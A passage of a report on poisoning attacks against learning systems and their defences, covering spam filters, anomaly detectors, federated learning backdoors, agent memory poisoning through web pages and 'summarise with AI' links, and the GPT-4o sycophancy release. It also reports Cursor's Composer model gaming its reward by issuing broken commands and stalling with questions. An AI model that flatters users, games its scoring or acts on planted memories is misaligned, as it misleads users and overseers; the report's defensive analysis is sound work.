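The test failed against the attack on a single future message. That attack raises the scores of words in a bid that hasn't arrived yet, and the 50 test messages may contain few of those words. The test misses a backdoor for the same reason, unless a test message contains the trigger.

Gradual attacks pass the check because the limit applies to one message at a time. An attacker could spread the dictionary over many short messages, each less harmful than some ordinary spam, and all of them would pass. Nelson and colleagues didn't try this, but the remedy is fairly clear. The operator can run the same comparison on everything from one sender, everything on one topic, and the whole batch. Checking groups also suits large models better, because fine-tuning a language model ten times for each rating is infeasible, while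 training a word-counting filter ten times takes almost no time.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's cut-offs after each round of training, reasoning that an attack raises the scores of all mail together. The filter no longer marked legitimate mail as spam. But when attack messages made up only 1 percent of the training set, it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

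### What forgetting costs

To keep up with change, a learner has to give old data less weight, which also makes it easier to mislead. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) calculated how much easier a simple kind of intrusion detector becomes to mislead.

The detector turns each request to a web server into a point, and keeps the average of n past points. If a new point lies within a distance r of the average, the detector accepts it and updates the average. Otherwise it raises an alarm. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a harmful point outside this region has to drag the average towards that point. Rejected points don't move the average, so the attacker does best by placing every point exactly on the edge of the region, on the side facing the harmful point.

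Suppose first that the detector keeps all its data. The first attack point is one of n + 1 points, so it moves the average by r/(n + 1). The second moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. Measured in radii, the distance D after i attack points is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of points the attacker needs:

i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Now suppose that the detector has a fixed window, and discards one old point for every new one. The total stays at n, so each attack point moves the average by r/n however many came before it. Then D = i/n, and the attacker needs

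i = nD

For n = 1,000, the two rules compare as follows.

| Distance in radii | Points needed if the detector keeps everything | Points needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

With a shorter window, the attacker needs even fewer points. If the window is 100 points, the detector adapts ten times as fast, and the attacker can move it three radii with 300 points.

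The fixed-window formula assumes that the detector discards a point equal to the current average. Discarding a random point gives the same result on average. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the average still moved at a steady rate when the detector discarded the old point most similar to the new one, although this rule sounds safer because it keeps the data varied. When each point consisted of many measurements, the rule was even less secure than the simple one.

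Keeping everything isn't a practical answer, because it slows honest change exactly as much as it slows the attacker. A limit on the attacker's share of the data is much more useful. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points and honest users supply the rest, and that the honest points are still centred where the average began. Each attack point pushes the average forward by 1/n radii. Each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, so the pull grows as the average moves away. The two balance when

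ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives D = ν/(1 − ν)

The average cannot be expected to move beyond this distance, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5 percent of the data can move it about 0.05 radii, and would need 75 percent to move it three radii. The length of the window now affects only how quickly the attacker reaches the limit.

Real attacks needed to go much less far than three radii. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) used 2,950 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of attack on such servers. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. The first row of the table shows that forgetting makes almost no difference at those distances. Success depended on the attacker's share of the traffic, which had to be at least 5 to 15 percent or so, depending on the attack. In one simulation,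 the predicted threshold was 15.2 percent, and the attack succeeded with 16 percent and failed with 14.

That is a high bar on a busy site but a low one on a quiet site. The proof also depends on honest data staying centred on the same point, even though drift is the reason for forgetting old data. If honest traffic is moving too, it no longer pulls the average back to where it started.

The average can also move so far that the detector begins to reject honest points, which then can't pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit on false alarms. When the detector rejects too many honest points, the operator reloads a safe earlier state. With an attacker's share of 5 percent and a false alarm limit of 1 percent, the average can move about 0.06 radii, so this protection has little downside, though it requires a supply of points that the operator knows to be honest.

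### When a whole batch is hostile

*Continual learning* means training one model on a series of datasets. Many continual learning methods keep no old examples, either to save storage or to protect privacy. They preserve what the model learned earlier by discouraging large changes to it.

In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker control of one dataset in the series. The attacker couldn't see the model or any other dataset, and only applied standard distortions such as blurring to the images, leaving the labels correct. Even so, the model became worse at classes it had learned earlier and learned later ones less well. When the researchers put the same distorted images into an ordinary training run with all the other data, performance on the other classes did not drop.

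The attacker's share of all the data was the same in both cases, but in the series the poisoned images made up an entire training step, with no clean images to counteract them. An operator should therefore apply sender limits within each batch and mix in approved older data where storage and privacy rules allow it. A batch should never consist of only one supplier's delivery.

Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before training on each dataset and checking it afterwards. If the check fails, they restore the saved model and skip the dataset. The check measures how much training has changed the model's internal responses, with a threshold based on the change produced by a first dataset that is assumed to be clean. If an attacker had already poisoned that dataset, the threshold would be wrong. The researchers tested this method on small image classifiers, so it may not carry over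 to language models.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask when any defence of this kind can be guaranteed to work. At each step, their learner minimises

(average error on the new batch) + (penalty for moving away from the previous parameters)

The defender chooses the penalty. The attacker knows the current model and the batch, and alters the data to do as much harm as possible. The defence succeeds if the model's avoidable error shrinks towards zero as batches accumulate.

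| Batches poisoned | Size of the changes | Changes push in a consistent direction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | None |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | None |
| A fixed number, however long learning lasts | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, with a suitable check |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Yes, with a suitable penalty |

The first row is the most worrying, because it describes a patient attacker who makes modest changes. Data that keep shifting in one direction look the same as real drift, so a penalty strong enough to resist the attack also stops the model from learning what has changed. "None" means that in some cases no choice of penalty guarantees success, though such an attack may still fail. The result covers only learners that use this type of penalty, and the proof doesn't account for what a defender may know about where each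 item came from.

Hu and Duan also point out that a large update can come from a poisoned batch or from a clean one that is correcting a model corrupted by earlier batches. Their check compares two consecutive updates in a way that cancels out the influence of earlier training. An operator without such a check can train an older, trusted checkpoint on the same batch. If the batch changes that checkpoint only a little but changes the current model a lot, the current model is suspect as well as the batch.

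Evidence about systems that learn from every item as it arrives is weaker. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) flipped labels in a stream of network data used to train five intrusion detectors. Flipping 40 percent of the labels reduced one detector's accuracy from 90 to 19 percent and another's from 94 to 29 percent. Two others stayed at exactly 94.2 percent, then fell to 5.8 percent when all the labels were flipped. These two figures add up to 100, which suggests that the detectors were giving the same answer every time, so their steady accuracy isn't evidence that they resisted the attack.

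The defence in that experiment added extra corrupted examples during training. With no attack, it cut one detector's accuracy from 94 to 11 percent, so the high score in one attacked case is hard to interpret. The drift alarms were also unreliable. One detector raised 13 alarms with clean labels and the same number with 40 percent of the labels flipped. An operator who checks for poisoning only after a drift alarm may check too late or have to check constantly.

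### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update went through most of the steps of gated learning but still made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have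 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This is the same weakness as in the test on single spam messages. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, but the harm seems to have come from the combination. Neither account gives results for the full update without the user ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the fault. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

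Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. No release test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of the testers' unease and released the model.

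The trial with users was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that flatters users will tend to get high ratings. At least one release test needs to measure something that the new training signal did not reward, such as whether the model tells users when their plans are bad.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Some users had the flattering model for about five days.

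No attacker was involved. Users gave high ratings to answers they liked, and training optimized the reward. But the release tests would have been no better at stopping users who deliberately pushed the ratings in the same direction, and manipulation with a narrower aim might not have been noticed by Sunday.

The company promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a score. It also planned an earlier trial with volunteers and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Letting judgement block a release is probably the most valuable change, since it can catch faults that nobody has written a test for. It will only work if people with doubts can resist pressure to meet a deadline. Requiring a written answer to every objection before release could help them do so.

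### Change plans for medical devices

American medical device law has a formal version of gated learning. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device must apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in its application for the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

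As the FDA's own slides set out, a plan has three parts.

- **The description of modifications** covers what the manufacturer intends to change.
- **The modification protocol** covers how it will make the changes, including how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it.
- **The impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

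For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from ten named hospitals. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95 percent of the fractures in a fixed test set, and to do no worse than the current version for any age group. The maker would not release a version that failed. Extending the program to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan. The FDA's guidance also covers how to modify a plan that the agency has already authorised.

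Setting the pass marks in advance removes the temptation, which OpenAI faced, to decide what the evidence means when a finished model is waiting. It gives less protection against unforeseen faults, because a plan written years earlier may not test for them. A new version could meet every condition and still be poisoned. A manufacturer worried about poisoning should include the sender limits and the audit of each batch in the protocol, alongside the accuracy targets.

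Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4 percent) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers found that 72 percent of the plans contained all four elements they looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. They called the low use a possible missed opportunity, but could not determine why more manufacturers weren't using the plans.

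A plan does not by itself allow a device to learn continuously. When the FDA published its final guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use. The 43 plans don't show that this has changed, since a manufacturer can use a plan to replace one locked version with another. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI-based devices by September 2026. These counts don't show whether any of the devices may keep learning without a check on each update, so a hospital should consult the particular device's authorisation documents.

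The rules for devices built on generative AI, such as chatbots that give medical advice, are less settled. On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

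## Learning where the inputs cannot be read centrally

A phone keyboard that suggests the next word learns best from what people type, but few people would let a company collect all their messages. *Federated learning* trains a shared model while the data stays where it is. Google has used it for Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple for the voice assistant Siri. Groups of hospitals and banks have used it to train models on records that each institution keeps.

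### How a training round works

Training proceeds in rounds. Hundreds to thousands of devices take part in each round of Gboard's training, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023).

1. The server picks some of the available devices and sends each one the current model.
2. Each device trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each device sends back its *update*, a list of the changes to the parameters.
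4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model.

The typed text never leaves the phone, but an update can still reveal some of it. OWASP warns that a dishonest server could extract users' data from the updates. Some systems therefore add *secure aggregation*, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In a simple version, each pair of devices shares a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts.

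Suppose the true updates of devices A, B and C to one parameter are 2, 3 and 7. A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 90. A sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72, B sends 3 − 50 + 90 = 43, and C sends 7 − 20 − 90 = −103. The server can't work out any single update from these numbers, but they add up to 12, the correct total.

### What an auditor can no longer inspect

Most checks for hostile training data need the data itself, or at least a record of who sent it. In federated learning, the data stays on the devices, and secure aggregation hides each device's update from the server. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, point out that this makes an attack easier, because the server can't detect an unusual update or trace it to its sender. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026)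 notes that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop a device from submitting a hostile update.

An auditor can still examine the training code, the total from each round, and the model before and after training. The operator can hold back the new model and test it, as in gated learning. But if the model fails, the operator can't remove one device's contribution and has to discard whole rounds. The available substitutes for reading the inputs mostly limit what a hostile device can do, without identifying it.

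### Limiting the size of each update

Without a limit, one device can outweigh all the others. In a round with 1,000 devices, averaging divides each update by 1,000, so a hostile device can multiply its update by 1,000 to cancel the division. The usual defence is a cap C on the length of an update u, written |u|, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server shrinks any longer update to length C:

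capped update = u × min(1, C/|u|)

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 devices in every round are hostile. Each can move the average by at most C/1,000, so together they can move it by at most C/100. Over 500 rounds they can move the model by up to 5C if they always push in the same direction and nothing opposes them. The honest devices could move it that far in about five rounds if they all pushed in the same direction.

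Updates from honest devices usually oppose the attackers' pushes. If the attack makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, these updates will move it back. Suppose they undo 1 percent of the displacement in each round. They then balance the attackers' push of C/100 once the model has moved about C, and further rounds gain the attackers nothing. But if the attackers target a phrase that no honest user types, the honest devices have no data to correct the fault, and the attackers may get much closer to 5C.

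In experiments, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021, *RoFL*) also found that capping the size of each device's update protects common inputs better than rare ones. Without a cap, one hostile device could plant a backdoor in a single round. A cap prevented this and stopped a device that took part in every round from teaching the model to misread ordinary handwritten sevens as ones, with hardly any loss of accuracy on other digits. Caps were much less effective when the attacker targeted only sevens written in the European style, which were rare in the honest data. A model has to learn from rare examples to serve unusual users well, and a backdoor can exploit this.

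The benefit also depends on the task. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a cap cut a backdoor's success rate on small photographs from 90 to 26 percent without making the model less accurate. In three tests on Reddit comments, backdoors still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time with a cap. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) proposes adding a little random noise after capping to mask any small hostile change that remains. With noise and a tighter cap, the success rate on photographs fell to 16 percent, but two of the Reddit backdoors still worked more than half the time.

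### Medians and trimmed means

The server can also replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less. Suppose five honest devices send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two hostile devices send 40 and 50. The average is 13.6, but the median is 1.1. A *trimmed mean* leaves out the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Leaving out two at each end also gives 1.1. According to *ByzSFL* (2025), a trimmed mean can tolerate up to half of the devices being hostile.

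Attackers can respond by sending values that are wrong but not extreme. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK*. They describe attacks that keep each value within the normal spread of honest updates, and one that copies a single honest device to give that device extra weight. They also warn that researchers usually test defences in isolation, against only a few attacks.

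Medians and trimmed means can also discard updates from honest minorities, such as people who type in a rare dialect, because those updates are unusual too. Both statistics require the server to compare individual values, which secure aggregation hides. Cryptographers could design a way to calculate a median on hidden values, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead of such methods prohibitive. An operator therefore often has to choose between these statistics and secure aggregation.

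### Limiting how often a device takes part

The server can choose only from available devices, so an attacker who keeps ten phones always available may get into many more rounds than ten ordinary users would. A minimum gap between one device's contributions prevents this. If the gap is longer than 500 rounds, an attacker who wants ten hostile devices in each of 500 rounds needs 5,000 devices instead of ten. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that the gap can't be longer than the number of devices divided by the number used per round. With a million devices and 1,000 per round, the longest possible gap is about 1,000 rounds.

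Google has limited each device to one contribution to Gboard's training in a set period, such as 144 hours, to protect privacy, because a model reveals less about a person who contributed rarely. *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) states that a timer on the device enforces the limit. The timer is enough to protect honest users' privacy, but an attacker who controls the phone's software could presumably switch it off. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests a stronger check, using a signature that keeps the device anonymous but reveals when it has submitted more than once.

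### Proving that a hidden update is within bounds

A server can easily apply a cap if it can see each update. Secure aggregation hides the updates, so each device has to show that its update is short enough. In Lycklama and colleagues' RoFL system, each device sends a *commitment*, which fixes the update without revealing it, and a zero-knowledge proof that the update is within the cap. The server rejects updates without a valid proof.

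These proofs take computing time on phones, and some designs need many exchanges of messages. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) needs three exchanges per training round, while the best earlier system with the same protection needed 9 to 13 for 1,000 devices. A hostile device can still misreport its data within the permitted range, but it can't stop the round from finishing. The guarantee assumes that the server follows the protocol and that the share of hostile devices stays below a set limit, which was at most 5 percent in the tests.

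A valid proof shows that an update is small, but a small update may still be hostile. *SLVR* (2025) adds a test in which other devices check, under encryption, whether the update makes the model more or less accurate on their own private data. This should catch updates that make the model generally worse, but it probably won't catch a backdoor.

### Training on sealed servers

In September 2026 Google described a different approach, which it already uses for Gboard, in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Only sealed areas of the server's chips can decrypt the data, and only to run programs that Google has listed in a public log. Each phone checks the log before it uploads anything. Outside auditors can read the programs without owning a participating phone, although Google can still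 supply some settings privately when a program runs.

Google built the system for privacy and faster training, but it should also make poisoning harder. Because the server does the training, a hostile phone can no longer send arbitrary parameter changes. It can only send false data, which is a weaker attack. The server also decides how often to use each phone's data, so an attacker gains nothing by switching off a timer. In principle, a listed program could search the decrypted text for repeated phrases and release only the counts. The protection depends on the chips, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current chips have known security limitations.

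### How much harm hostile devices do in practice

In early demonstrations, Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a word predictor with 80,000 participants and found that eight hostile ones could make a backdoor work half the time. Attackers who could only falsify their data needed 400 to do the same. In another test, one hostile device, chosen for a single round, planted a backdoor that worked every time. The server in these attacks did not cap the size of updates. Capping them and adding noise reduced the harm but also made the model less accurate.

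Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that much of this research exaggerates the danger. Some researchers had assumed that attackers control a quarter of all devices, or 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1 percent realistic for attackers who only falsify data, and 0.01 percent for those who take over the training software. Even 0.01 percent would be 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at $25 each, before paying anyone to run the attack.

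At these shares, and with a cap in place, attacks reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 1 percentage point. The researchers also ran the strongest attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of devices hostile. By the arithmetic above, those devices could have moved the model by up to 5C, as in the worked case. Yet accuracy fell by less than 5 percent, and it did not fall at all with a trimmed mean.

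Their claim that plain averaging is also "highly robust" is less convincing. The paper's introduction reports that accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 83.4 to 73.4 percent when 0.01 percent of devices were hostile, but a later section gives a loss of about 2 points for the same kind of attack. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a system, though they also know better than most what attacking one would involve. The researchers assume that the operator already keeps out fake devices. If an attacker can imitate thousands of phones on one computer, the cost of buying phones no longer matters.

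The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' eight participants in 80,000 are the 0.01 percent that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic. The papers also cover different attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied backdoors, while Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only general degradation, which updates from honest devices tend to correct. Shejwalkar and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about a backdoor with a rare trigger.

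Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions. They chose 10 of 100 devices at random for each round and gave them uneven data, speeds and connections. Many attacks became weak or erratic, especially on tables of data such as shopping records. One attack that succeeded on shopping records also ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text.

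Chen and colleagues let attackers control 1 to 10 percent of devices, at least ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. But they tested plain averaging with no defence, which is what much of the industry offers. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, 11 listed no protection against poisoning.

An operator should at least cap updates, limit participation and make fake devices hard to set up, because these measures take little effort and stop the simplest takeovers. They don't make federated learning safe where one rare, deliberate error could do serious harm. Federated learning among a few hospitals is easier to protect, because each hospital is known, is bound by contract and can have its data audited on site.

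### Agents that learn by writing notes

Some AI agents keep notes between sessions, which can alter their behaviour without changing any parameters. These notes present a similar problem because they may be too private for the operator to read. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memories, describes the process roughly as follows.

1. Before a session, the software retrieves stored notes that seem relevant to the user's request and gives them to the model.
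2. During the session, the agent reads web pages, files and the results of its tools.
3. After the session, the software updates the notes:

   M(t) = U(M(t − 1), record of session t)

M(t) is the memory after session t, and U is whatever procedure extracts and merges notes. If the agent reads a hostile sentence on a web page in step 2, the software may store that sentence in step 3 and retrieve it weeks later. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's account or the memory software.

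In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents and web pages to plant false memories about the user in AI assistants. The assistants stored them in up to 99.8 percent of attempts with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and up to 95 percent with the Chinese model Kimi-K2.6. For the attack to succeed, the assistant must also retrieve the false memory and act on it.

Researchers also disagree about how realistic the attacks studied here are. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker can write directly to the memory or use the victim's account, and recommends studying attacks through web pages and tools instead. Defences are at an early stage. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing protections against hidden instructions only partly cover memory attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks made when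 the software saves a note work much less well against attacks more complicated than a plainly false entry, such as those where the harm comes from several notes together.

### Attempts to plant memories

People already try this outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reported that its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant promotional memories. Most were attached to buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source.

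All the senders were real businesses, including one that sells security products, and several offered health or financial advice. Free tools for making such buttons were marketed as a way to get an assistant to cite a website more often.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not count how many succeeded. It said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. The count also leaves out most of the web, because the researchers looked at links in email. The findings are good evidence that ordinary companies will try to influence an assistant's memory, but they don't show how many users received biased advice.

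### Why written memory is easier to audit and undo

A user can read 300 of an agent's notes in 25 minutes, at five seconds each, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading 13 billion parameters. Many assistants let users view and delete what they have stored, and Microsoft recommends that users check for entries they don't remember making. Users are well placed to do this because they know which preferences are real, and no outsider has to see the private notes.

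The user can also test a suspicious note easily, by asking the same question several times with the note and several times without it and comparing the answers. Testing one training example this way would require training the model again. Deleting a bad note takes a moment and leaves the others intact, while rolling back a trained model also loses whatever it learned from honest data since the earlier version.

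These advantages depend on how the software keeps its notes. If it merges ten notes into one summary, a false claim can survive after the user deletes the note it came from. Each note should record its date and source, including whether it came from the user or from outside material. The software should also keep earlier versions of its notes, and ask the user before saving anything because of instructions in a web page or document.

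Reading the notes won't reveal every attack. "Prefers Relay for invoices" may be a real preference or an advertisement, and few people check their assistant's memory regularly. Deleting a false note doesn't reverse a purchase the agent has already made or remove a false claim the agent copied into a shared document. If the developer later trains a model on conversations that the note influenced, the error can pass into the model's parameters, and deleting the note won't remove it from there.

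## What isolation costs and how to weigh it

Isolating a learner from live signals makes it harder to corrupt, but it also reduces accuracy, costs money and sometimes weakens privacy. An operator should estimate these effects separately, because they depend on different decisions.

| Cost | How to estimate it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to drift | Score old saved versions on recent data | Longer gaps between updates |
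| Delay in fixing known faults | Days from report to release, times the harm per day | Slow checks |
| Audit staff and computing | Hours and computing per batch | More updates, more false alarms |
| Retraining | Computing per update | More updates, or starting from an older checkpoint |
| Rare field conditions the model never learns | Error on a test set gathered in the field | Keeping field data out of training |
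| Private data that auditors see | Number of people whose records auditors open | More reading by people |

The operator can put a price on the first four fairly easily. Users bear most of the last two, so those are easy to overlook. Even under closed training, a developer can measure how much worse a model performs because its training data lacks rare conditions, since field data used only for testing doesn't change the model. For example, a speech recognition company could record 500 volunteers whose accents are missing from its training data and compare the error rate on their speech with the average.

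### Malware detectors

Malware detectors lose accuracy quickly because malware authors keep rewriting their programs. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of Android apps and tested it on later ones. Its F1 score, which is close to 1 only if a detector catches most malware and most of its flags are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months.

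Over seven years, a detector that never changed missed an average of 38 percent of malware. When analysts labelled 200 new apps a month for retraining, the average fell to 14 percent with the best earlier method of choosing the apps, and to 9 percent with the study's own method. According to estimates cited in *DRMD* (2025), an average company can review about 80 apps a day, so labelling 200 would take two and a half days. It could not review every new app, because developers may submit up to 10,000 a day to Google's store.

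Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, followed detectors for longer. They trained four kinds on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The results below are for the detector that began with the highest F1 score.

| Apps from | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The detector did not get worse at recognising harmless apps, perhaps partly because it flagged fewer apps of any kind. The decline was uneven. Performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017 and between 2023 and 2024, but was better from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. On an older dataset, the same kind of detector fell from an F1 score of 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed at about that level. An operator therefore needs to measure drift on their own data over several periods.

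When opponents adapt, delaying updates also harms security. A malware author who finds a way past a detector two days after an update can keep using it for 28 days if updates come every 30 days, but for only five if they come weekly. The operator has to weigh this harm against the risk of poisoning, and a longer check can make the system less safe overall. More frequent updates don't fully solve the problem. According to *TESSERACT* (2024), malware detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

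### Advertising and recommendation

Fresh training data also matters in advertising, but the measured losses from a few days' delay are much smaller. According to *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), training a click predictor daily instead of weekly reduced its error measure by about 1 percent. Combining two kinds of model reduced it by more than 3 percent. Facebook had more than 750 million daily users at the time, so even a 1 percent improvement could be worth a lot of money.

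In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok. They tested the value of rapid updates on seven days of public advertising data. They trained a model on the first five days, then let it keep learning during the last two and varied how long new learning took to reach the version that made predictions. The score is the chance that the model ranks a clicked ad above an unclicked one.

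| Delay | Score with continued learning | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

With a five-hour delay, the system kept about two-thirds of the gain it made with a half-hour delay. Reducing the delay from an hour to half an hour added only 0.02 percentage points. An operator with similar data could run automatic checks for an hour and lose almost no accuracy.

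The effect was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where continued learning improved the score by 14 to 18 percent over seven days compared with training in batches. Liu and colleagues don't report how old the batch-trained model was, so nobody can work out from this result how much each hour of delay lowers the score. ByteDance also sells the system to other companies, and the paper includes no test of how easily hostile users could manipulate it.

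Delay does little harm in one part of the same system. The model stores separate numbers for each user and each item, and a shared network combines them. ByteDance sends new user and item numbers to the live system about once a minute, but updates the shared network only once a day. The company saw "no conspicuous loss" from this, though it gives no figures. The shared network changes slowly because it learns from everybody's behaviour at once.

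Liu and colleagues also report that saving backup copies only once a day caused almost no loss of quality. This is weaker evidence that a day's delay is harmless, because almost all users would still have the latest version after a machine failure. They calculate that a failure would erase one day of learning for about 15,000 of 15 million users, once every ten days.

### A coding tool that learns from its users

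The software company Cursor sells a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company trains it on users' responses. In a simplified version of their method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

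0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25 percent chance of acceptance.

With this kind of learning, delay makes the training data less useful as well as making the model older. The method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to collect more data. Releasing a version and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. If the company held each batch for a week, it would have to take far fewer steps or train on responses to an older model.

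The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer poor ones to ignore. This comparison between a new model and an old one doesn't show how much of the improvement came from updating every two hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Cursor used a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, and could release an improved version as often as every five hours after running it through a set of tests. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response time fell by 10.3 percent. Again, there was no comparison with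 slower updates, and Cursor has a commercial interest in presenting its method favorably.

Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in how Cursor scored it. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Rapid updates let the company correct such faults quickly, but they also expose users to each fault within hours. A hostile group that found a similar gap in the scoring could exploit it just as quickly.

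### The price of reading the data

Language models have made it inexpensive to read documents for an audit. If 250 of 200 million documents are poisoned, an auditor needs to sample about 2.4 million to find at least one with 95 percent confidence, according to the sampling formula for audits. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,700 tokens. At that length, the sample contains about 4 billion tokens and the whole set 340 billion.

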